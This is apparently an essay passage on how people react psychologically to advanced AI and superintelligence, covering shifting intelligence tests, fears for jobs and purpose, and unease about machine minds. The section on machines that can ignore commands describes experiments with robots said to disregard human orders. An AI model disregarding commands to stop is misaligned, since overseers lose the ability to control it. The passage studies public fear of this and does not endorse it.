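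These effects are small to moderate, and participants answered questions only minutes after the video or article, so it is uncertain how long the effects last outside an experiment. *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*, an Oxford Internet Institute project on prolonged contact with AI, starts from the observation that researchers know little about how such contact changes people's views of one another. Wounded pride is an unlikely cause of the effects, because Kim and McGill measured how threatened people felt in the dancing-robot experiment, and controlling for this did not change the results.

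Kim and McGill's findings are compatible with Santoro and Monin's. Santoro and Monin asked which traits are essential to being human, while Kim and McGill asked how much of those traits ordinary people have. A person could consider warmth essential to being human and also conclude, after talking to a very patient chatbot, that most people are not especially warm.

### Which robot would a superintelligence resemble?

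Superintelligence shares a trait with each of Kim and McGill's robots. Bostrom's 1998 definition includes social skills, so a system that met it would read people's moods and respond to them better than a good therapist. This social skill should produce assimilation, but the system would also be far beyond human ability, which should produce contrast.

However, X-ray vision is an imperfect model for the second feature, because people don't have it at all, whereas a superintelligence would mostly have abilities that people have, but to a much greater degree. Kim and McGill mention earlier research in which people who compared themselves with the basketball player Michael Jordan rated their own athletic ability lower. Comparison with a superintelligence could likewise make people seem more stupid, though also warmer and more human. Whether that hurt them would depend on which quality they cared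 about.

People's reactions may depend more on how developers present a superintelligence than on how intelligent it is. If it designed drugs in a data centre, it would resemble the diagnostic system, which did not change people's view of humanity, but if it talked to them every night in a sympathetic voice, it would resemble the therapist. Psychologists could test this now by describing the same superhuman system in both ways.

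### When machines pass the test

Santoro and Monin began their research because of how people reacted when AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program, was defeating the world's best Go players. According to Simmons, people who discussed the news often seemed defensive, and the talk drifted towards what AI still couldn't do. Computer scientists have a much older complaint, which they call the "AI effect", that once a machine can do something, people stop regarding it as a sign of intelligence. Santoro and Monin use the same name for a change in people's idea of humanity rather than their idea of intelligence.

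Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* opens with a thought experiment from the author's friend, who suggests that if people in 1995 could have examined today's AI, most would have considered its intelligence humanlike or even superhuman. He thinks AI has already reached the goal and that people keep changing it.

When people drop a test of intelligence after a machine passes it, either they want to keep intelligence for themselves or they have learned from the machine's success that the test measured less than they had thought. A school that used spelling to identify good writers, for example, would be right to change its entrance exam after spell-checkers arrived, whatever the teachers felt about computers.

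Dates help to tell these explanations apart. If someone criticised a test, or named a harder one that should follow it, before any machine had passed, the criticism cannot be a reaction to the machine's success. But a famous test attracts so many critics that somebody will nearly always have objected early, so an early objection is most informative when it comes from the same people who later reject the result. A late objection can also be sound, because how a machine passes may reveal a flaw that nobody had foreseen. For late objections, it helps to ask whether the machine lacks the ability that the test was supposed to detect, and whether the critic would hold the same thing against a human being.

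### Chess after 1997

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue proved him wrong when it beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and could only play chess.

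Attention soon turned to Go, which has too many possible moves for that method. Two months after the match, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go. I. J. Good, who gave the first of the standard definitions of superintelligence, had written in *New Scientist* in 1965, 32 years before Deep Blue won, that Go would be harder to program than chess because it depended more on judgement. The claim that Go was harder was therefore not just a hasty retreat after the defeat at chess. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in 2016, about eighty years earlier than Hut had guessed.

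The timing of Hofstadter's change of mind about chess is more suspicious. In February 1996, after Deep Blue had won a single game against Kasparov, he remarked that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He revised his view after the machine won, and we know that progress in AI distressed him. But he had also made a clear prediction that was turning out to be false. Deep Blue played superbly and understood nothing else, so despite his distress, he had good reason to conclude that chess did not require general intelligence.

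### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes.

Machines took about 75 years to pass Alan Turing's test of whether they could be mistaken for a human in conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, reported an experiment in which judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, far more often than they picked the real person. When it had no character to play,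 they picked it only 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that turns people's statements back into questions, 23% of the time.

Most people did not treat this as the arrival of thinking machines. Pantsar (2025) observes in *Intelligence is not deception* that earlier reports of programs passing the test also had relatively little effect. Anyone who believes that people move the goalposts to defend human distinctiveness could cite this as a strong example, since a program had passed the field's most famous test and few people cared.

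The dates suggest a different explanation, because doubts about the test came before Jones's successful experiment. In 1966 ELIZA persuaded some users that it understood them, which showed how easily conversation can mislead. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that a system could produce perfect replies by following rules, without understanding what it said. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago. In August 2024 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell predicted in *Science* that the test would be "yet another casualty of our shifting conceptions of intelligence" (quoted in *What I Read*, 2024). Before his experiment, Jones himself told Communications of the ACM that it was unclear what score would count as winning, and that players who expect the models to do well are more likely to mistake a human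 for a machine.

Before the 2025 result, The Conversation's *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence* called a pass good evidence of intelligence, though not of consciousness. Anyone who agreed then but dismisses the result now has to explain what changed. They could reasonably point to the gap between 73% and 36%, since the same model passed or failed depending on whether it acted a part. That suggests the test measures impersonation at least as much as intelligence. The objection would apply to people too, since being unable to pass for a teenager wouldn't make a brilliant mathematician less intelligent.

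### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests are a useful case because their designers have explained why they made each change. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which one simple rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet argued that skill at a particular game, such as chess, is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can obtain it with enough practice data. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something unfamiliar. He made this argument five years before a machine did well on his own test.

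That happened in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit and 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet responded that passing did not amount to AGI and that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. The organisers said they had been working on it since 2022, well before o3, but outsiders cannot verify how early they settled its contents.

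The third version has a clearer record. The organisers released sample games from it in July 2025, when AI systems still failed most of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the means of reaching it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, launched the full version in March 2026. Its results show how quickly AI systems have caught up since then:

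| Date in 2026 | System | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's memory-management features | 99.9% |

People can solve all of the games. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, because the higher score depends on software features OpenAI designed. On the original 2019 puzzles, several systems now score about 98%.

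The designers look for tasks that people find easy and current AI systems cannot do, so machines are bound to start far behind on every new version. Their low scores at each launch are not evidence of bias against machines, or that machines are generally weak. The designers are openly moving the goalposts because a test that every system passes can't measure further progress. But readers may wrongly judge the whole system by a weakness that the designers deliberately chose to test.

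In December 2024 Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Few critics of AI commit themselves to a criterion like this. Because he has stated one, others can point out if he later changes it, and he has some protection against the charge that no machine could ever satisfy him.

### Telling defence from discovery

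In all three cases, the early record supports discovery over defence as an explanation for what experts did. Good preferred Go as a test in 1965, Searle criticised tests of conversation in 1980, and Chollet stated his objections in 2019. But experts are a poor guide to everyone else, because they advance their careers by finding flaws in tests. Santoro and Monin noticed defensive conversations after AlphaGo's victories among people who may never have heard of Good's article.

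Judgements of the same piece of work also depend on who is judging. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked 129 people to rate the reasoning in two unlabelled texts, one by a human and one by an AI system. At least nine in ten correctly identified which was which. Those who preferred the human text focused on the AI text's faults, while those who preferred the AI text praised its use of evidence, although the studies it cited were made up. Both groups seem to have been biased, in opposite directions. The average ratings suggest that the human text was simply better, but the experiment cannot confirm this because it used only one text of each kind.

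A better experiment would fix the standard in advance. Researchers could ask people which achievements would convince them that a machine was intelligent, then return a year or two later with a machine that had done some of them. They would ask anyone who was no longer convinced to explain why, then describe a person who had succeeded in the same way and ask whether that person was intelligent. People who applied their new objection only to the machine would be defending a boundary between humans and machines, while those who applied it to both would have changed their minds about the test.

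A superintelligence would by definition outperform people on almost every cognitive test, leaving them few others to propose. People who had dropped earlier tests because the tests were poor would have to admit that the machine was more intelligent than they were, while those who had been defending human uniqueness could still say that intelligence was never what mattered about human beings. They might be right, but they would no longer be disputing what machines can do.

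## Fears for status, work and purpose

A person who thinks love is what makes us human may be untroubled by a machine that reasons better than people do, but still dread its effect on her own life. She could lose her status, her income, or the sense that her efforts matter. These losses can come separately. A retired champion whose records fall loses status but keeps his pension. A warehouse worker who never thought of himself as the best at anything can lose his wages to a robot. A volunteer whose charity replaces her with software loses no pay and little status, but may feel that nobody needs her.

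Earlier automation usually left people something else to do. *Work and Organizational Psychology Looks at the Fourth Industrial Revolution* describes a common reassurance that technology destroys some jobs but creates others that are less repetitive and more intellectual, and that workers can retrain for them. A weaver's daughter could become a clerk, and the clerk's son could become a programmer. Each move could restore income, standing and a sense of being useful. A superintelligence would threaten all three because it would also be better than people at intellectual work, including jobs nobody has invented yet.

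Some work would probably remain. People might do physical jobs until robots could do them as well, and some customers would prefer a human. Economists also point out that a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs one, because her time is worth more in court. Similarly, people could do tasks that would be a wasteful use of a superintelligence. But if computing became cheap enough, few such tasks would be left, and they might pay very little. They would also give a former surgeon little status or sense of purpose.

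### Working beside a better machine

In *Head and Heart*, a doctoral dissertation in psychology, Grundke (2023) predicted that people would feel that their status was threatened when a machine outperformed them, and that this threat would make them less willing to work with it. Two experiments supported the first prediction and contradicted the second.

In the first experiment, 104 students in Germany joined a video call with NAO, a small humanoid robot. They had to solve 40 word puzzles while the robot supposedly did the same, and whoever contributed more would have a better chance of winning 25 euros in a raffle. The students then received fake feedback saying either that the robot had supplied 80% of the solutions or that they had supplied 80% themselves. Afterwards, they rated statements such as "Soon, this robot will have higher status at work than I will have" from 1 (strongly disagree)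 to 7 (strongly agree).

The average threat score was 3.64 among the supposed losers and 2.56 among the supposed winners, a large difference (*d* = 0.89). But the two groups were about equally willing to interact with the robot, and students who felt more threatened tended to be slightly more willing (a correlation of 0.22).

NAO's childlike appearance might have made the students view it more favorably, so the second experiment, with 589 participants, used a simulated AI system with no body. Losing to the machine again raised the threat score, from 2.39 to 2.96 (*d* = 0.40), and this time the losers were more willing to work with it than the winners were (4.79 against 4.12). Threat and willingness were again positively correlated (0.27).

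The likeliest explanation is that a machine that solves puzzles well seems both threatening and useful. Perceived usefulness had a correlation of 0.68 with willingness and 0.26 with threat. From these figures we can estimate the relationship between threat and willingness among people who found the machine equally useful:

$$\frac{0.27 - 0.26 \times 0.68}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.26^2)(1 - 0.68^2)}} \approx 0.13$$

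The original correlation falls by about half. The remaining correlation is weak but still positive, so these results don't support the assumption that feeling threatened makes people reject a machine.

But these findings don't show that people who feel threatened like AI. In the second experiment, participants who had rated AI in general lower beforehand later felt more threatened. People can dislike a technology and still use it, as a shopkeeper may accept card payments because his competitors do. Grundke asked about willingness to interact with a machine, and someone willing to do that could still support a ban on superintelligence.

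The threat was also mild. Even the losers' average ratings were below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so on the whole they disagreed that the machine threatened their status. Nobody's real job was at stake, and the machine was a partner that could help with the task. A superintelligence might have no use for a human partner. Workers would then feel the threat without the benefit that seems to have outweighed it in the experiment, although they might still benefit as patients or customers.

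### Losing a job to a robot or to a person

Grundke's experiments had no group that lost to another human, so they cannot show whether a superior machine threatens people more than a superior colleague does. *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) had already compared the two in 11 scenario studies and surveys with more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America.

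Most participants thought it better for a human than a robot to take over other people's jobs, but the preference reversed when they considered their own. In one scenario reported by Workplace Insight (2019), 67% preferred a human replacement for other workers, but only 40% did for themselves.

Employees are less upset at being replaced by a robot than by another person, seemingly because it does less damage to their self-worth. People compare themselves less with machines than with other people, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019). Participants still thought robots a greater threat than humans to their economic future. People who had recently lost their jobs reacted similarly. Christoph Fuchs, one of the researchers, concluded that someone who loses a job to a robot needs new skills more than a boost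 to self-esteem.

The study separates concerns about status from concerns about income, and its results are evidence against wounded pride as the main source of resistance. A machine rival hurt participants' self-regard less than a human one did, but made them more afraid about money. Pride in their own work also can't explain why they felt more anger and sadness at the thought of strangers losing work to robots than to humans. That reaction looks more like sympathy or a sense of unfairness.

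This protection may not survive superintelligence, because it depends on people not comparing themselves with machines. Few people compare their strength with a crane's, but a system that talks, jokes and gives better advice than they do is much easier to see as a rival. The participants also imagined losing a job while other people kept theirs. If everybody lost their work to the same machine, they would feel less personal shame but have fewer places to look for another job.

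### When anger falls on other people

People who fear losing work to a technology don't always become hostile towards it. *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) reports 12 studies with a total of 31,581 participants. Seven used American and European survey data from 1986 to 2017. People who thought automation was worse for workers tended to view immigrants more negatively, even after the researchers adjusted for political ideology and for worries about other threats to employment, such as inflation and companies moving jobs abroad.

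Further studies linked concern about automation to support for tighter immigration policy. Perceived realistic threat (to jobs, resources, safety or power) and symbolic threat (to the group's values and identity) each explained part of the link. In the last study, participants decided whom a company should lay off to cut costs. They chose a larger percentage of immigrants when the company was adopting new technology than when it was restructuring its departments.

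Other researchers have found that some people blame foreigners for the effects of automation. *Misattributed blame* (2021) finds that American workers whose jobs were at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade and favour limits on immigration. Buzzelli (2023), in *Automation, Globalization and the (Mis)perception of Risks*, finds a similar pattern in six advanced economies and interprets it as a response to lost status.

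But thinking about robots can also make people more tolerant. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) reports six studies with 3,312 participants. In one, 323 people read either that robots were increasingly taking human jobs or that this trend was largely a myth. Those who read that the robot workforce was growing rejected an average of 0.38 out of four groups as neighbours, compared with 0.59 among the others. The effect was small (*d* = 0.22), and the researchers attribute it to a stronger sense of common humanity, since the differences between Christians and Muslims seem minor compared with the difference between people and robots.

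Both sets of results may be right. Workers are rivals when a company has a limited number of jobs, but when people consider who would make a good neighbour, robots may remind them of what humans share. A poll on hostility to AI could therefore miss much of the reaction to superintelligence, because some frightened people would demand tighter borders instead. PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* reports another indirect reaction. In three experiments, a perceived threat from robots slightly increased people's preference for hierarchical societies, though the effect was weaker when they thought society could manage robots well.

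Researchers sometimes treat fear for jobs as partly a misunderstanding. *The Dual-Edged Sword Effect of Human–Robot Collaboration on Migrant Workers' Well-Being*, a study from China, attributes workers' anxiety partly to seeing robots take over repetitive tasks and partly to their limited knowledge of the technology. It argues that robots have also created jobs and have not displaced human labour on a massive scale. That may be true of factory robots, but it would not reassure a worker worried about superintelligence, which could do many of the new jobs too.

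### Douglas Hofstadter and Lee Sedol

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter argued that a program could not compose music like Chopin's or Bach's without experiencing the world and its emotions. The composer David Cope then wrote a program, Experiments in Musical Intelligence, whose imitations of great composers fooled many listeners. In 2014 Hofstadter told a group of Google engineers that Cope's program had terrified him, as Melanie Mitchell recounts in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence*. He worried less about machines harming people than about simple methods succeeding and making the human mind seem shallow.

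Language models made these fears worse for Douglas Hofstadter. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* transcribes a 2023 podcast interview in which he called the collapse of his core beliefs traumatic. He had once expected that computers would take hundreds of years to get anywhere near the human mind. Now he felt "diminished" and "extremely inferior", thought about AI every day, and was more depressed than he had been for a very long time. He even felt that it might be right for machines to eclipse people, because people forget and contradict themselves so often.

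This is strong evidence that the idea of superintelligence can hurt someone's pride. Hofstadter was admitting that he had been wrong, so he was unlikely to be exaggerating for effect. But he also thought it conceivable that AI would destroy humanity, and he said that a handover lasting hundreds of years might be acceptable. Humanity would end up just as inferior after a slow handover, so he must have feared more than inferiority.

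He came to believe in superintelligence even though the prospect hurt him badly, which also contradicts the claim that people refuse to believe in it because the idea is painful.

Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo four games to one in 2016 and retired three years later. CNN (2019) quotes his explanation that even if he became the best player, there would be "an entity that cannot be defeated". He may have minded the futility more than the lost rank, since he mentioned the "frantic efforts" it would take to become number one. He had other reasons too. Futurism reports that he had left the Korean professional league in a dispute over money, and that his nationality kept him out of the leagues in China and Japan. On Korean television he said that AlphaGo had "influenced" his decision, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*. In 2024 he told the New York Times that people had largely lost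 their awe for creativity and originality since AI appeared.

By 2026 Lee Se-dol sounded more cheerful. The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it* reports that in March he used AI agents to build a Go program on stage in about 20 minutes, and said afterwards, "The human game can continue". In August he told an audience that he too had lost his job to AI and that there was no need to panic, according to Yeon's *I too lost my job to AI* (2026). He now seems to worry about control. The Korea Herald's *Rivals reunite in Seoul a decade after AlphaGo showdown* (2026) quotes him calling AI a potential partner but warning people not to lose control of it. An AI company organised the March event and Google organised the reunion, so he may have been more polite than he would have been elsewhere.

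A single account like Hofstadter's shows that the idea can hurt someone, but not how common that reaction is. Lee gave different reasons at different times, perhaps all of them true, which shows how hard it can be to identify the cause. Both men are also unusual, since Hofstadter had spent decades writing about what makes the mind special and Lee lost to a machine in front of a worldwide audience.

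### Do the cleverest people resist most?

If wounded pride drives resistance, it should be strongest among people whose status depends on their intelligence, such as professors, lawyers and chess masters. Hofstadter and Lee fit this prediction, but we know about their reactions because they are famous for their intelligence, and a plumber who felt the same dread would be unlikely to be interviewed about it.

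In interviews with more than 80,000 Europeans between 2012 and 2017, blue-collar workers were more likely than office workers to have negative feelings about AI, according to an analysis by Timo Gnambs and Markus Appel described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Rage Against the Machines* (2021). *Digital divide, skills and perceptions on digitalisation in the European Union* found that 87.5% of people with little education feared that robots and AI would take people's jobs, over 20 percentage points more than among graduates.

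In the same survey, 48.1% of the less educated and 45.2% of graduates thought a robot could do their own job. The less educated were more afraid even though they were only slightly more likely to think this, perhaps because they expected more trouble finding other work and so feared for their income.

But these surveys are a poor test of the prediction. They asked about robots and AI at work when neither could do much of what a lawyer or professor does, so educated people had little reason to feel outclassed. *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction* gives arguments on both sides about whether fear of replacement reduces job satisfaction more among low-skilled or high-skilled workers. Low-skilled workers may suffer more because they have fewer jobs to move to. A superintelligence could leave high-skilled workers with few jobs to move to as well, and their attitudes might then change.

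Many people building advanced AI are counterexamples to the prediction. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was a chess prodigy and has won a Nobel Prize, and he looks forward to AI bringing a golden age of science. But success in AI has raised his standing, so his enthusiasm doesn't show how he would feel if AI lowered it. Other talented people may also be gaining status from AI for now. In July 2026, Lee said that the top Go players make the best use of AI, which has widened the gap between them and everyone else, according to the Seoul Shinmun's *Top players use AI well* (2026). Even if AI outperforms every human, people who use it to gain rank over others have a reason to welcome it.

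A better study would compare people with the same occupation and income, such as a few hundred similarly paid lawyers, to see whether those who most prize their cleverness are the most opposed to superintelligence. Until someone does this, the claim that such people resist the idea most rests on anecdotes.

### What would be left worth doing?

One version of the worry about purpose starts from the premise that an activity is worth doing only if it produces something that would not otherwise exist, or produces it better. If a superintelligence could do everything better, nothing people did would meet that condition, so nothing would be worth doing.

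Most people have never been the best at anything, and they find purpose in being needed. Nearly every doctor is worse than the best doctor in the world, but their work still matters because the best doctor can't see every patient. A single superintelligence that could treat only ten patients a day would also leave most doctors with plenty to do. Superintelligence threatens people's sense of purpose because developers could copy such a system. If everybody had cheap access to an excellent machine doctor, mediocre human doctors would no longer be needed, at least for diagnosis.

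Chess and sport provide a reply to the argument's first premise. People still train for marathons even though cars are faster than runners. They also still play and watch human chess tournaments, although computers have been better than the world champion since the 1990s. The philosopher Bernard Suits explained this in *The Grasshopper* (1978) by defining a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A marathon runner wants to reach the finish by running, not by the quickest available means, and a machine can't do that for her. Better machines can also improve human play. ZDNet Korea's *The smiling Lee Sedol* (2026) observes that professional Go players became much stronger by studying AI's moves.

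Lee's retirement shows that this reply doesn't work for every player. According to the Kyunghyang Shinmun's *Hassabis and Lee Sedol meet again* (2026), he had been proud of playing creatively, and after playing AlphaGo he felt like a frog in a well, a Korean idiom for someone who has seen only a tiny part of the world. Players who want to beat other people lose nothing when a machine becomes stronger, but those who want to discover the best moves lose a great deal, because the machine will probably find them first.

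The same distinction limits the reply outside games. A scientist looking for a cancer drug wants patients to recover. If a superintelligence could find the drug in a week, she could still spend ten years searching for pleasure, but she could not ask patients to wait for her. Their illness is an obstacle that nobody chose. Lee has said that AI is taking over steps in work on energy, new drugs and disease (Kim, 2026, *AI plays Go like a god*). If such work became a game, it would still be challenging, but it would no longer serve the purpose that made it matter.

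Some activities matter partly because of who does them. A machine might read a bedtime story more expressively than a tired father, but the child wants her father to read it. A widow may want a eulogy from someone who knew her husband, even if a machine could write a more beautiful one. Superintelligence would leave these activities largely intact, along with games and learning for its own sake, which refutes the claim that nothing would be worth doing.

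It may be little comfort to someone who has built her life around useful work, and her distress would be reasonable even if she had never cared about being the cleverest. It is harder to say whether her distress would justify preventing superintelligence. A researcher's need to be useful is a poor reason to withhold a cure from the people she wanted to help. But if billions of people lost the work that gave their lives meaning and found nothing to replace it, that would be a serious harm to weigh against the cures.

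## Fear of a mind that people cannot control

People who keep their jobs, status and sense of purpose could still fear what a superintelligence might do to them. Psychologists who study such fears often begin with mind perception, which means attributing agency (planning and acting) and experience (feeling and sensing) to another being. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) traces these two dimensions to a 2007 survey about the mental abilities of 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God. Respondents rated the robot about as low on experience as a dead person, but put its agency between a young chimpanzee's and a five-year-old child's.

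### How much mind people see in AI

Ladak and colleagues asked 975 US adults about a wider range of machines. Each participant saw pictures and two-sentence descriptions of 13 entities from a set of 26, which included 14 AI systems. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each entity could make plans, work towards goals and exercise self-control (agency), and how far it could feel pain and pleasure (experience).

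The AI systems' average agency scores ranged from 21.9 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39.4 for Cicero, Meta's program for playing the board game Diplomacy. Adult humans scored 93.7 and a rock scored 4.0. For experience, the systems' scores ranged from 4.9 for the Roomba vacuum cleaner to 16.9 for Jennie, and participants thought ChatGPT was about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. Much of the public does not yet see AI systems as having minds, let alone feelings.

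Anthis and colleagues found that 10% of Americans believed ChatGPT was sentient. In another study, people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing its answers to three short prompts. Ladak and colleagues cite both findings. Daily conversation with much better systems may have raised such ratings since then.

Participants read that AlphaZero could beat the best human players at chess and Go, yet they rated its agency, like that of every other AI system, below an ant's. They were probably judging whether an entity pursues aims of its own rather than how intelligent it is. If so, people could believe that a system was superintelligent and still see little mind in it.

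People can also worry about harm from a machine that they don't think has much of a mind. Ladak and colleagues asked how wrong it would be for each entity to harm a person, and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. A Tesla self-driving car scored 54.6, the highest of the AI systems and about the same as a chimpanzee. Cicero scored well below the car even though it ranked first for agency, perhaps because a car, unlike a board-game program, can run somebody over.

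### From strange faces to strange minds

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, but find them disturbing when they look almost human. He called this drop in liking the uncanny valley. Stein and MacDorman (2024) observe in *After confronting one uncanny valley, another awaits* that designers often avoid it by giving robots stylised, cartoonish faces.

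Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, argued that a humanlike face disturbs people because it makes the robot seem able to feel. They showed 120 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar. Some saw its lifelike face, while others saw only the wiring at its back. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who saw the face reported more unease (1.77 against 1.32) and thought Kaspar more capable of pain and fear (1.71 against 1.30). The two groups rated its agency similarly.

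In the next experiment, which showed no face, 45 people read about a supercomputer that was simply powerful, could plan and act on its own, or could feel hunger, fear and other emotions. In a third experiment, 44 people read about a man who was normal, could not plan, or could not feel. The table gives their average unease on the same five-point scale.

| Description | Supercomputer | Man |
|---|---|---|
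| Ordinary | 1.22 | 1.88 |
| Unexpected agency | 1.36 (can plan) | 1.98 (cannot plan) |
| Unexpected experience | 3.27 (can feel) | 2.88 (cannot feel) |

People seem to expect humans to have feelings and machines to have none, and to be disturbed when either expectation is wrong. It is hard to explain fear of superintelligence in the same way, because a superintelligence must be able to plan but need not feel anything.

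But the supercomputer's agency was modest. Gray and Wegner suggest that it left people calm partly because they are used to machines that act on their own, whereas nobody has encountered a machine that could outplan every government. The groups were also small, with about 15 people each. In *Mind-Reading Machines*, Grundke, Stein and Appel describe a later study in which people found a robot with feelings the eeriest, but also found a robot with agency eerier than one that was only a tool. Agency may therefore cause some unease too.

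### The uncanny valley of mind

In *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, Stein and Ohler (2017) tested whether a machine's apparent mind could disturb people when its appearance stayed the same. Their 92 participants all watched the same recorded conversation between two characters in virtual reality. According to ZME Science, a woman complains about the heat and a friend who is late, and a man sympathises. The researchers told some participants that humans controlled the characters and others that computers did. They also varied whether they described the characters as following a script or acting on their own.

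Participants found the scene eeriest when they believed the characters were autonomous AIs. They rated the characters' human likeness and attractiveness similarly whichever explanation they had heard, so appearance cannot account for the difference. Stein and Ohler called the effect an "uncanny valley of mind" and suggested that a perceived threat to human distinctiveness might contribute to it.

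*Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities* (Grundke, Appel and Stein, 2024) tested the effect on larger samples of 391 German speakers and 617 Americans. Participants read about a robot called Ellix, described either as able to think and feel or as a simple tool. On a seven-point scale of eeriness, the German speakers rated the robot with a mind 3.38 and the tool 1.91 (*d* = 0.98), while the Americans rated them 3.78 and 2.40 (*d* = 0.74). The differences are substantial, although both groups rated even the robot with a mind below the midpoint of 4.

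The two descriptions also differed in how much control people had. The robot with a mind could act independently, while the tool only followed human instructions. Participants may have disliked the independence more than the thoughts and feelings, but the experiments did not test the two separately.

Grundke and colleagues also measured belief in a single God, because they expected religious people who regard humanity as the pride of creation to react especially badly to a robot with a mind. Prior dislike of robots widened the gap in people's reactions to the two robots, and enthusiasm for technology narrowed it, but religious belief did not widen it in either experiment. The result for religious belief is weak evidence against the view that the unease comes from a threat to humanity's special place, because religiosity only indirectly measures how much people care about that place.

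These results are weak evidence of how people would react to a mind far beyond the human level. Mori expected people to like robots again once they were perfectly humanlike, and some researchers think the same could happen with minds. But a superintelligence would surpass human intelligence rather than match it, and its mind might not be humanlike at all. People might find it even eerier, or they might stop comparing it with themselves, as they have with calculators.

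### Machines that can ignore commands

In *Stay back, clever thing!*, Liebold, Ohler and Stein (2019) had 125 people meet a virtual-reality character in a laboratory. Participants believed the character was an autonomous system for assessing personality. Their sense of control over the situation and their attitudes to human uniqueness both helped to predict how threatened they felt, and those who felt more threatened were more averse to the system. The evidence is correlational, so fear might have reduced people's sense of control rather than the reverse.

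*Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) reports an experiment in which Americans watched a video of robots performing various tasks. The researchers told some participants that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and told the rest that the robots could only obey. The first group saw robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, and to human identity and distinctiveness. They also had more negative attitudes to robots and were more opposed to robotics research.

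Most experiments in the field measure discomfort, but Złotowski and colleagues also measured whether people wanted the research to go ahead. Realistic threat and identity threat both helped to explain the increase in opposition, but realistic threat was often the stronger predictor. If injured pride were the main cause of opposition, identity threat should have been stronger, though pride may still be part of the explanation. The design may have favoured realistic threat, since a robot that can ignore the command "stop" is an obvious safety hazard.

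People also seem to want control over what machines know about them. In two experiments with 335 and 536 participants, Grundke and colleagues found that a robot that could detect people's thoughts seemed eerier than one that could detect their emotions. They argue that people are used to others noticing their emotions and have learned to manage what they show, but have little practice hiding their thoughts. A superintelligence might infer people's plans from their behaviour well enough to cause the same discomfort, even if it had no feelings of its own.

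A robot that needs no supervision is more useful but also harder to stop, so its autonomy can both attract and repel people. *Robocalypse?* reports an experiment in which 163 German students felt more conflicted about a robot called VIVA when it was described as more autonomous, although they did not list more conflicting thoughts and feelings about it.

*Who's Afraid of Robots?* (Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio, 2014) argues that a lack of direct control is not in principle a reason to fear machines, and that the real task is to work out how much people can safely delegate. An airline passenger, for example, has no control over the aircraft but is usually right to stay calm, because she can rely on the pilot's training, on inspectors who understand the aircraft, and on the pilot's own wish to land safely. With a superintelligence, people might be unable to check its work and might not know what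 it was trying to achieve. They would then lack the passenger's reasons for staying calm, and it would be reasonable to fear losing control.

### A split between mind and matter

The psychologist Iris Berent thinks the fear has a deeper source. In *The real reason we're afraid of robots*, published in the Los Angeles Times, she argues that people intuitively treat mind and matter as separate. They expect a ball to move only when something touches it, but they aren't surprised when a person gets up from the sofa and walks to the fridge. AI doesn't fit this division because it is made of silicon and plastic but seems to think.

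According to Berent, people protect the rule by assuming that the machine has an immaterial mind and a will of its own. She argues that this mixture of mind and matter frightens them, and that they mistake their fear for a sign that the machine is hostile. She points out that stories about rebellious artificial beings are far older than computers.

Her account could explain why people imagine AI rebelling, when they mostly imagine other technologies having accidents or being misused. But two of its steps are doubtful. Berent uses Siri and the Roomba as examples of machines that break the rule, yet the participants in Ladak and colleagues' study saw little mind in either, and few people are afraid of them. A broken expectation also doesn't have to frighten people, since audiences enjoy seeing a conjuror make a ball roll by itself.

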